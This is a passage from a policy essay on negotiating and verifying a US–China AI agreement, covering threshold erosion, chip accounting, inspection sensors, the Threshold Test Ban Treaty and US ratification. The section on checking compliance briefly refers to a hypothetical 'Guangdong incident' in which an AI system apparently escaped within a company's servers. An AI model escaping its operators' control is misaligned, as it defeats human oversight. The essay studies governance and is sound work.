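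The chips still needed American export licences, and the two governments had not settled the terms. The US government wanted safeguards against the chips or their computing power reaching China, and firm Emirati investment in the United States in return. American companies received some licences for data centres in the UAE that autumn. The US Commerce Department did not announce that it had authorised sales to G42, the Emirati company at the centre of the project, until 19 November, about six months after the announcement of the project. It allowed the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, far below the numbers reported in May.

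No legislature had to approve a treaty in this case, and neither country saw the other as a military rival. The delay came largely from announcing a total before settling the conditions. There was still some mistrust, mostly about a third country, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much delay announcing first can cause by itself. Six months is a reasonable minimum to expect when governments announce an AI agreement with its main conditions still open, and rivals should expect longer.

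### What six months does to a fixed limit

A limit on AI can lose much of its meaning while negotiators are still drafting it, whereas a missile limit agreed in 1974 still covered roughly the same danger in 1979. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls about 3.6-fold in six months and 8.5-fold in ten months.

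Suppose two governments announce that any group spending more than $1 million on AI agents to search for flaws in software will need a licence. They choose that figure because it buys the amount of skilled work they consider dangerous. Drafting then takes six months, about as long as the Board of Trade took to hold its first meeting. Approval takes another four. The middle column below assumes the cost of the agents' work falls at the benchmark rate. The right-hand column uses the slower rate that Scher and colleagues cite for training calculations, a threefold fall each year.

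| Time since the announcement | Cost of the work that $1 million first bought | Training needed for an ability that first took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 6 months | $277,000 | 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| 10 months | $118,000 | 4.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| 20 months, as in the Iran talks | $14,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

When the licensing rule took effect, ten months after the announcement, a group could buy 8.5 times the original amount of work without a licence, though nobody would have broken a promise or changed the text.

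The average may understate the problem for the most advanced abilities. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls by about 66 per cent a quarter at first, so the same performance is almost nine times cheaper after six months. Two years later, the decline has slowed to about 32 per cent a quarter. Negotiators usually want to limit what only the best models can do, so their figures would go out of date while costs are falling fastest.

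The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates for particular tests and levels of performance that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Benchmarks consist of short, checkable questions, while the cost of a real hacking operation also includes failed attempts and human supervision. So the exact figures in the table are much less certain than the direction.

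#### Why cost and training compute differ

The 13-fold figure refers to the price of running a finished model, whereas training compute is the number of calculations used to build it. The price can fall because chips get cheaper, because competition forces companies to cut their profits, or because a smaller model learns to do the same work. A price cut does not change the number of calculations in a training run, so the 13-fold figure does not show how quickly a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP loosens. On the estimate in the right-hand column, the cap becomes about three times looser each year.

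Training and running models are still connected. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* identifies compute for both as a main driver of progress, because many models give better answers when they work for longer on a problem. If a treaty counted only training compute, a developer could stay below the cap and, once running a model became cheap, make up some of the difference by using more compute on each answer.

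Limits on ability move in the opposite direction. Suppose an agreement required governments to register every model that scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model reached it for 0.04 cents. A rule written for a few leading companies would soon apply to many small ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the most advanced models. A fixed ability threshold could therefore cover hobbyists within about a year, too many for inspectors to visit.

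Drafters therefore have to choose between a fixed limit on spending or training, which lets through more dangerous work each year, and a fixed limit on ability, which covers more people than anyone can check.

### Keeping the numbers current

The simplest remedy is a review clause, which requires the parties to reconsider a limit by a set date. The Vladivostok terms included one that required new talks on further limits no later than 1980–1981. AI develops too quickly for such a long gap, so a review every six months would suit it better. But if the clause only requires a meeting, the old limit stays in force if the parties meet and don't agree on a new one.

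A schedule written into the text avoids that problem. SALT II would have lowered the ceiling on launchers and bombers from 2,400 to 2,250 at the end of 1981 without further negotiation. An AI agreement could cut its training threshold by a factor of three each year. But the drafters would have to guess how fast AI will progress, and a sudden breakthrough could make the schedule too slow.

An adjustable annex is more flexible because the parties can change it by a simpler procedure than the one for amending the treaty. The main treaty contains the lasting duties, such as the duty to license large training runs, and the annex contains the numbers. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can similarly tighten the reduction schedules for chemicals it already controls without new ratifications. Such a decision binds all parties, and a two-thirds majority can make it if attempts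 at consensus fail.

Washington and Beijing would hardly accept being outvoted, and a treaty between two parties has no majority short of unanimity. But if both must consent to every change, either can keep an outdated threshold in place by refusing. The drafters can reduce this risk by specifying what happens when the parties disagree. For example, the threshold could fall by a factor of three each year unless both governments agreed on another figure. A government that wanted a looser limit would then need the other's consent, and could not keep the old threshold by blocking a meeting.

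The first agreement may also be easier to reach if its numbers can be adjusted later. By Fearon's reasoning, a threshold that lasts six months is less worth fighting over than a permanent one. The parties would shift much of their fight to the rule for changing the threshold, since whoever benefits from that rule would benefit every year. Legislatures may also object if officials can change the substance of a treaty after the vote. The drafters could meet part of that objection by setting limits in the main text on how far officials can adjust the numbers.

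Annexes work well for thresholds, test methods and lists of contacts, but badly for the central bargain. If the two governments disagree about whether to limit military AI at all, leaving the question to an annex only delays the dispute until it reaches a technical committee with no authority to resolve it.

### Choosing an order

The choice depends first on who can remove the main obstacle. If removing it requires a trade that only leaders can make, a framework is worth announcing early, as at Vladivostok. The leaders' officials should agree the written record and check every technical term in it before the announcement. Ford and Brezhnev would have done better to name cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber as unresolved than to cover them with wording that each side understood differently.

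When officials could finish the text within a few months, they should do so before announcing the agreement. An incident channel meets this test because its rules need no scientific discovery and require few concessions from either side, and a small group could draft them in private. The two governments have already announced their channel, but they can still say nothing more about it until they can publish contact points and a threshold.

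An interim agreement makes sense if waiting is dangerous and a limited restraint would reduce the danger. It should withhold enough benefits that a final agreement is still worth having, and missing its end date should hurt both sides. A short pause in one clearly defined activity might qualify. A general two-year limit on AI development would be a poor candidate, because negotiators would first have to solve nearly all the problems of a permanent limit.

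Whichever of the three orders the two sides choose, they can also check their agreement before announcing it by having each delegation write down what its government will have to do the following Monday. If the lists differ, or if either is empty, the two sides have agreed on less than they are about to announce.

### Applying terms before entry into force

Governments can sometimes use a finished treaty before ratification by agreeing to apply it provisionally. They usually agree to this in the treaty itself, and the terms are legally binding for as long as the arrangement lasts. Provisional application is therefore a stronger commitment than the restraint that followed SALT II, which was only political.

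Provisional application can last a long time. On 1 June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on their maritime boundary in the Bering Sea, and applied it provisionally from 15 June. The US Senate consented in 1991. Russia's parliament had still not approved it three decades later, yet both countries continued to use the line.

Provisional application cannot help a framework that has no agreed text, because there are no terms to apply. It also does not remove the need for domestic authority. A president can direct federal officials to answer a hotline, but cannot use an unratified agreement to impose duties on private companies beyond what existing law allows. In AI agreements, provisional application best suits the steps governments can take themselves, such as naming contact points, making test calls and exchanging notices.

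Either government can normally end provisional application by simple notice, so it is a weak basis for a restraint that involves a major sacrifice. A country might stop a large training project only to see its rival leave soon afterwards. The risk is small for an incident channel. Military and civilian officials on both sides could start using the line on the day of signature and correct the procedures before the agreement becomes harder to change.

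## Checking compliance and settling disputes over inspection

Once an agreement applies, provisionally or in full, the evidence that would reveal a breach depends on what the parties promised. The table assumes that the two sides have defined their terms.

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Can another government collect it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of serious AI incidents | Proof that an event met the threshold, that officials knew of it, and that no call came in time | Partly: victims' records and news reports reveal some events, often late |
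| Human control of major military decisions | Orders, software settings or logs showing that a system acted without the required approval | Hardly ever, except through spies or defectors |
| Limit on training compute | Undeclared chips, or declared chips doing forbidden training | Partly: inspectors could count chips today if a government let them in, but checks on what the chips do are experimental |
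| Rule on how models are used, such as safety tests before release | A released model that skipped or failed the tests, or that differs from the one tested | Partly for public services; hardly at all for internal or military use |

A broken promise to warn is the easiest of these to discover, because a serious incident usually has a victim. Vaynman and Volpe suggest in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that for technologies like AI, governments may do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities, because they can observe an action's effects. But they learn of a violation only after the damage is done. In the invented Guangdong incident, Chinese engineers would find the intrusion in their own network and could then check whether a warning call had come, but they could not discover an escape that stayed inside an American company's servers.

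Human control is much harder to check, and even inspectors with full access might not be able to verify it. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a national leader whose only information is an automated system's confident recommendation to launch. An inspector could confirm that the leader gave the order and still know very little about how much control the leader had.

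To check compliance with a rule on how AI is used, inspectors have to establish that the model a company released is the one it tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a partial solution. Some Nvidia chips can run a program in a sealed area that neither side can read or alter, so both governments could approve the test code and compare the tested model's weights with those in service. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state, and the tests are immature. Inspectors would also have to know about every running copy, which is realistic only if the weights never leave a closely watched data centre.

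### How the main methods work

Scher and Thiergart organise their report around tasks such as locating chips and ruling out large training runs. (Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty.) *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates checking that declared uses of AI chips are what the operator claims from detecting undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Both reports assume that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat.

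| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy monitoring | Large sites, and power use that does not fit the declarations | Available now | Misses small sites and cannot show what chips compute |
| Chip accounting | Missing or undeclared chips | Counting is possible now; secure location reports from chips are not ready | Smuggling, and chips sold before the count began |
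| Data-centre inspection | Number of chips, their wiring, and removals | Possible now, with permission | Takes many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Checks on declared work | Training disguised as permitted work | Designs and laboratory tests | Faked signals and records; few computers that both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | Possible now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

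Analysts using satellite images start by looking for large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. They then estimate how much electricity a site can use and compare that with the chips its government has declared there. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A group of 16 draws up to about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, which is too little for satellites to detect.

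Chip accounting has four steps.

1. Governments establish a starting count from owners' declarations, sales records and inspections.
2. They follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. This is practical because few companies can make advanced chips.
3. They confirm that the chips stay there, using cameras, repeat visits or location reports from the chips themselves.
4. Operators keep a register of what the chips did. Inspectors check it, and the hours they cannot confirm must be too few for a forbidden training run.

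To check a chip's location, servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after two milliseconds proves that whatever answered is within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in the chip's place.

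The fourth step leaves little room for error. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, a plausible rate for an H100. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the maximum in MIRI's draft, then takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a run just over the limit would use only about a tenth of its capacity. If the operator could link ten such centres, it could hide the run in about 1 per cent of each centre's capacity. Sixteen unmonitored chips would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup>, where the draft starts to require approval. Exempting small groups of chips therefore weakens the upper limit far less than the approval threshold.

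Inspectors can do much of the counting without new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive. A live video tour, in which an auditor directs the camera, is less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes these tours as relatively established, but audits of the capacity that cloud companies sell to customers as novel. It recommends these methods for enforcing American export controls and presents that work as a trial for wider agreements.

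Inspectors could also limit how chips are connected. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group but very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's text replies but not the much larger flow of data needed to train across several groups. Nobody would have to read the operator's code, but inspectors would need regular access to check that no one had added a cable.

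#### Checking what the chips are doing

To check a declared workload, inspectors can choose part of the operator's records, rerun the computation and compare the results. They would have to do this in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to arrange.

The operator must also be unable to rewrite the records afterwards. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passes through. Inspectors would keep the fingerprints and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspectors would pick fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without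 showing it to the inspectors. The device is still a design, though its designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the building by wire. It would not stop the training itself, and guards would still have to search for hidden drives.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work, which meant answering prompts or sitting idle, and used it to flag anything that looked different. On the test day, the chip switched between permitted work and 188 short episodes of training. The monitor detected every episode, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in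 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The monitor learns only from permitted work, so inspectors do not have to guess how an operator might cheat. Kimpson contrasts this with two other experiments from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, in which software learned from labelled examples of training. That software was 97 to 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions, but detection fell when training was disguised in some unfamiliar ways, in one case to 43 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp used an additional test to recover most of the detection they had lost.

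Kimpson's method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When he added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the monitor no longer detected any training disguised in one particular way, and no alarm revealed the fault. Inspectors could not have found the fault by running obvious training as a check, because the monitor still flagged obvious training. He used a small model and did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor. The result is promising for a single chip, but the method is far from ready for use under a treaty in a data centre with thousands of chips.

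#### Asking the people involved

Some of the engineers working on a secret training programme may reveal it. Inspectors can interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies, while a whistleblower programme offers staff a private channel and protection. Scher and Thiergart think both methods are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues agree that the methods are simple and have precedents, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. This caution seems right for China and for classified American projects, where an engineer who talked to foreign inspectors could go to prison. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without the other side's permission, but a government may be unable to show the evidence from those sources to anyone else.

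### Why governments refuse inspections

Even a method that works is useless if the inspected government will not allow it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a serious military advantage. If no level of inspection does both, no agreement is possible.

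In their model, one state may try to arm in secret. Let *λ* be the chance that its effort produces a new weapon in a given period, which everyone then notices, and *τ* the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the joint gain from keeping the deal instead of letting it collapse, *G* the cheat's gain from having the weapon, *k* the cost of trying, and *δ* the weight that both states give to the next period. A deal without inspections is possible if

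*δ* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *δ* × *λ* × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If *λ* is 0.1 and foreign intelligence alone gives a *τ* of 0.2, the bracket equals 0.28. Inspections that raised *τ* to 0.8 would raise the bracket to 0.82 and nearly triple the expected penalty. But inspections can also improve the inspecting state's chances in a war or an arms race. If the improvement is large enough, the inspecting state itself has a reason to break the deal.

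Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect the regime, although it had no banned weapons to hide. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

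American and Soviet negotiators found a way to check compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles while limiting what inspectors could see. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed access to far fewer places. At one missile factory, a sensor at the exit could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

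In AI, how much verification compromises secrecy depends on what inspectors need to see. Model weights are a difficult case because anyone who copies them gets much of the value of the training, and Trump wants to protect the American lead. But inspectors can test a model without taking a copy, so secure hardware could make this risk manageable.

Military workloads are harder to inspect because the logs that would prove an officer approved a strike would also reveal targets, sensors and reaction times. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies and found that agreements failed for almost every one that was both hard to distinguish from civilian technology and widely used across the economy and the armed forces. They expect AI to fall into this "dead zone". No one has yet designed an equivalent of the factory sensor for military AI, one that would show human approval and nothing else.

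A list of chip locations would reassure a rival but also give it targets. The risk is greater under MIRI's draft, which foresees action to disrupt dangerous AI projects. Location reports from chips could be limited to a general area, but inspectors need an exact location. The largest commercial data centres are hard to conceal anyway, so declaring them would give away less than declaring military ones.

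Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state is complying. Both governments would have to trust it to be impartial and keep secrets, and the CIA's penetration of the UN inspections in Iraq gives Beijing a reason for doubt. Kimpson's sensor and the fingerprinting device are meant to achieve the same result by technical means, without showing inspectors the operator's models or data.

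Negotiators also need a rule for when a host refuses a visit. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal a breach in itself, and that other parties could presume it indicates a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption can be wrong, as it was in Iraq. A safer rule would treat refusal as a procedural breach with its own penalty, and give the host a short deadline to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

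### How many sites to visit and how many alarms to believe

Suppose two governments declare 100 data centres, two of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 20 chosen at random. The chance that they miss both is (80/100) × (79/99), or about 64 per cent, so the chance of visiting at least one is about 36 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, they would need to visit 69 sites.

| Sites visited out of 100 | Chance of visiting at least one of the two in breach |
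|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 69 | 91% |

The calculation assumes that both offending sites are on the list, that no one knows in advance which sites the inspectors will choose, and that a visit to an offending site always exposes the breach. If such a visit exposes the breach only half the time, 20 visits have about a 19 per cent chance of success. If it always does, visiting 20 sites chosen at random each year would have an 89 per cent chance of finding an offending site within five years, provided that two sites remained in breach throughout. A developer could finish a forbidden training run long before then. Random visits would never find a data centre missing from the list, so chip accounting has to come first.

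Sampling works better with records than with buildings because a computer can check thousands of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if one in 1,000 were false.

Inspectors must also decide what to do with an alarm. Suppose a treaty between two countries covers 1,000 data centres, and 100 of them are in violation. A test that catches 90 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant centres would flag 90 centres correctly and 45 wrongly, so one alarm in three would be false. The same calculation could apply to monthly reports, or to the parties themselves in a larger treaty.

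This result assumes that the error rates are known and the same for everyone, and that 10 per cent cheat. If only 1 per cent cheated, about 85 per cent of alarms would be false. Requiring a second, equally accurate test to confirm each alarm would cut that share to about 3 per cent in the original example, but only if the two tests' errors were unrelated. It would also miss more cheats, because the two tests together would catch 81 per cent of them.

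Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when thousands of chips are monitored. If 10,000 chips each had a sensor that raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, inspectors would receive more than 27,000 a day. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. An agreement should therefore require a request for an explanation and a separate check before either government publicly accuses the other.

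### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing over measurements of this kind. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but did not enter into force until 11 December 1990.

The negotiations took only five weeks. Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that scientists from both sides argued their case at the blackboard during formal meetings. Political leaders chose the limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defense secretary insisted on at least 150.

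Each country planned to measure the other's tests from the earthquake waves they produced. Scientists converted the strength of the waves into an explosive yield with a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction,

where *M* is the measured magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* come from earlier tests of known size. The correction allows for local geology. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens the waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well. The same bomb therefore looked larger when it exploded in Kazakhstan. American scientists knew about this effect from a test in Alaska in 1965, when the Nevada formula turned an 80-kiloton explosion into an estimate of 300.

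To address this, the negotiators agreed that each country would give the other the true yields of earlier tests and details of the rock, so that both could set the right correction. But the countries would exchange this data only on ratification, and some senators hesitated to approve the treaty because they doubted the measurements that the data would have improved.

In 1976 both governments agreed to observe the 150-kiloton limit while they waited. The US Air Force soon reported Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 a scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the evidence suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 until 1990, American administrations accused Moscow of "likely" violations, based partly on those estimates. British scientists used a method that gave lower yields, and Ifft says specialists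 eventually accepted it as more accurate. He adds it is still unknown whether any Soviet test exceeded the limit.

Officials also misused the margin of error. The yield estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and an equal chance of appearing to exceed 600, so a cheating state could not have relied on errors in its favour. Combining three independent seismic methods would have reduced the uncertainty from a factor of two to about 1.5.

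President Jimmy Carter had set the treaty aside to seek a complete ban on testing. Before ratification, Reagan wanted a new method of measuring yield, known as CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of crushing indicates the yield. The administration said this method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic stations could be about as accurate.

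The two governments tested the methods together that year. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. The US government said the test had complied. It could well have been right, since measuring a 140-kiloton explosion to within a factor of 1.3 could give any result from about 108 to 182 kilotons. American officials had been less willing to give Soviet tests the benefit of the doubt when readings were uncertain.

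Even so, the experiment gave both sides more confidence. They agreed on new protocols that provided for advance notice of every test, CORRTEX measurements above 50 kilotons, on-site inspection above 35 kilotons, and seismic stations on each other's territory. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September 1990. Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests under the new rules, but the Soviet Union stopped testing before the Americans could monitor one of its tests.

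Sources explain the 16-year delay in two ways. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* presents disagreement over verification as the obstacle and the joint tests as the solution. Van der Vink and Paine blame a dispute inside the US government about whether to limit testing at all. Both men favoured a complete ban, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had helped set up monitoring stations in Kazakhstan, but their evidence is good. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal for 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union while criticising seismologists for lacking Soviet data. A former Pentagon official wrote that opponents of a test ban saw it as an advantage that CORRTEX could not verify one. Ifft also blames politics, and notes that neither supporters nor opponents of testing much wanted the treaty. The measurement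 problem was real, but negotiators already largely knew how to solve it in 1974.

An AI agreement could avoid part of this delay by exchanging calibration data before ratification, perhaps through provisional application. Each government could let the other's experts place sensors in one civilian data centre, run a mixture of declared and disguised work, and compare the results. The two sides should also agree in advance how to treat errors, because developers may not be able to predict exactly how much computation a training run will use. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1974, when they agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would lead to consultation and would not count as a violation.

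### Whether AI limits can be verified

Lin argues that any agreement to limit military uses of AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites could count missile silos but cannot see software. Inspectors inside a building would have to read the code running on each computer, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion about AI more generally, and add that governments would refuse inspectors the access they need.

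Scher and Thiergart accept that most of the technical methods are years from use, but they argue that physical access can often replace them, since inspectors can count chips, install cameras and restrict cables. They therefore think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to start very soon. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress, though interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence could provide some assurance earlier.

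Much of this disagreement arises because the promises differ. Lin's argument is convincing for a promise to keep weapons under human control, because the same computers can run a permitted system or a forbidden one, and an operator can switch between them before inspectors arrive. It is weaker for a limit on large training runs, because inspectors can count chips and trace cables without understanding the code. They would still have trouble with better algorithms and with training spread over many small sites.

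Physical access also makes a technical problem political. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, and Coe and Vaynman explain why it is usually missing. The two governments might admit inspectors to commercial data centres and exempt military ones. On the earlier assumption about chip speed, though, 1,000 exempt chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month. The same chips would need about eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a limit at that level could still work with a small military exemption, but it would also permit much more capable models. Negotiators would have to settle the training limit and the number of exempt chips together.

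## Getting approval in the United States

Once American and Chinese negotiators have settled their terms, the president has to choose a legal form for the agreement. The Constitution sets out a procedure only for treaties, which need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Later practice added two main kinds of executive agreement. Congress can approve one kind by ordinary law, often a joint resolution passed by both houses and sent to the president for signature. The president makes the other kind, a sole executive agreement, on his own constitutional authority. He can also make a political commitment, which is not legally binding. Treaties are now a small minority of binding agreements. Between 1980 and 2000, the United States concluded 375 treaties and 2,744 other binding agreements.

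| Form | Who must approve | Usual speed once the text is ready | What a later president can do | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Months to years | Withdraw, in practice without asking the Senate | Often needs a separate law before it binds companies |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Months | Withdraw, but not repeal the law that Congress passed | Congress can attach conditions |
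| Sole executive agreement | The president | Days or weeks | Withdraw | Must rest on the president's own powers, and cannot generally create new duties for companies |
| Political commitment | The president | The same day | Drop it at any time | No legal obligation and no new powers at home |

The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump withdrew from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, both without asking the Senate. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court threw out the case in 1979 without deciding whether he needed the Senate's consent.

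But a president cannot repeal a statute alone. If Congress wrote limits on AI into law, companies would have to obey them even after a president left the agreement with China, unless the law was written to expire with the agreement.

The limits of a sole executive agreement are less certain. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court has upheld such agreements for settling claims against foreign governments, but courts have said little about how far the president's power to make them extends. The State Department has relied on that power alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for a joint US–Ukrainian investment fund. A binding agreement on who answers an AI hotline would be more modest than either.

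### Counting votes in the new Senate

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, so 34 can block it. Democrats will hold 56 seats to the Republicans' 44 when the new Congress meets in January 2027 (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026). That total includes two senators who caucus with the Democrats (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). If all 56 supported an AI treaty, it would still need 11 Republicans. New START won 13 Republican votes in 2010, so 11 is possible, but that treaty continued a kind of arms control that both parties had practised for decades.

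A joint resolution would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate in the Senate. It would also have to pass the House, which Democrats will control.

Support for an agreement with China has been partisan so far. All 17 senators who wrote to Trump in September were Democrats, and IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. Many Republicans would hesitate to support such a pause, but they might accept a narrower agreement from Trump that they would reject from a Democrat, much as nearly all Republican senators voted for the INF Treaty when Ronald Reagan asked them to.

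Winning two-thirds of the vote may not be enough if the Senate changes the terms. Senators can attach reservations and other conditions by simple majority, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. From January, Democrats could therefore add conditions without Republican votes. If they required access to Chinese military data centres, for example, Beijing might refuse the amended deal. The Foreign Relations Committee can also decline to act on a treaty.

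### When an AI limit is an arms limit

Congress has restricted how the president can make arms control agreements. Section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code bars any action under that chapter "or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". It makes exceptions for action under the treaty power and for limits that Congress authorises by further legislation. The original 1961 rule covered any limit on arms. Congress added the test of military significance in 1994, which leaves the president room to agree to minor limits without Congress.

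The section defines neither "armaments" nor "militarily significant", so the table gives a reading of how the rule would probably apply to AI.

| Promise | Does the rule apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | No | It limits no forces or weapons |
| Political commitment to keep humans in control of major operations | Probably not | It creates no legal obligation |
| Binding ban on a class of autonomous weapons | Yes, if the weapons matter militarily | It limits what the armed forces may have |
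| Binding limit on commercial AI training | Probably not | Civilian data centres are not ordinarily armaments |
| Binding limit that also covers military AI training | Probably, if the limit is tight | It could stop the armed forces from developing weapons software |

Limits on commercial training are the hardest to classify. A lawyer could argue that the rule applies because the Pentagon buys commercial models, so a limit on companies would also limit what it could buy. But by the same argument, limits on steel or jet fuel would count as arms control. MIRI's draft treaty would be much easier to classify because it would cap all training, with no exemption for the armed forces. The president would therefore need either a treaty or a new law.

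A president who wanted to act alone could try to use the rule's wording to get around it. The old version referred to action under "any other law", while the current one refers to "any other Act". The president's lawyers might argue that the rule doesn't cover a sole executive agreement, because such an agreement rests on the Constitution, which is not an Act. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote in *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972) that Congress meant the original rule to stop presidents from setting arms limits on their own. A court might never settle the point, because judges have often found that people challenging foreign policy decisions lack standing, a personal injury that entitles them to sue.

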